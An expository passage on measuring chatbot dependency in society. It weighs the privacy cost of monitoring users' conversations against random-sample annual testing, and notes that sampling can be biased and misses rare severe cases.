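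Monitoring may itself add to the harm. To find out whether people are becoming dependent on chatbots, someone would have to monitor the same users' conversations for months, including those about illness, marriage or suicide. Kasirzadeh counts surveillance among the disruptions that weaken a society, partly because people censor themselves when they believe someone may be watching. Privacy rules kept Sharma and colleagues from following individual Claude users. This protected the users, but it also kept the researchers from seeing any harm that built up across conversations.

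Monitors can track common changes by testing a random sample of users instead of watching everyone. If 10% of people can no longer do a task unaided, a sample of about 3,500 would estimate that share with a margin of error of one percentage point. Participants could agree to take a short test every year without handing over any conversations. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which could bias the estimate. The method also fails for rare harms. If one user in 1,000 develops a severe dependency, the sample would probably include only three or four of them, so monitors would have to rely on reports from doctors and families.
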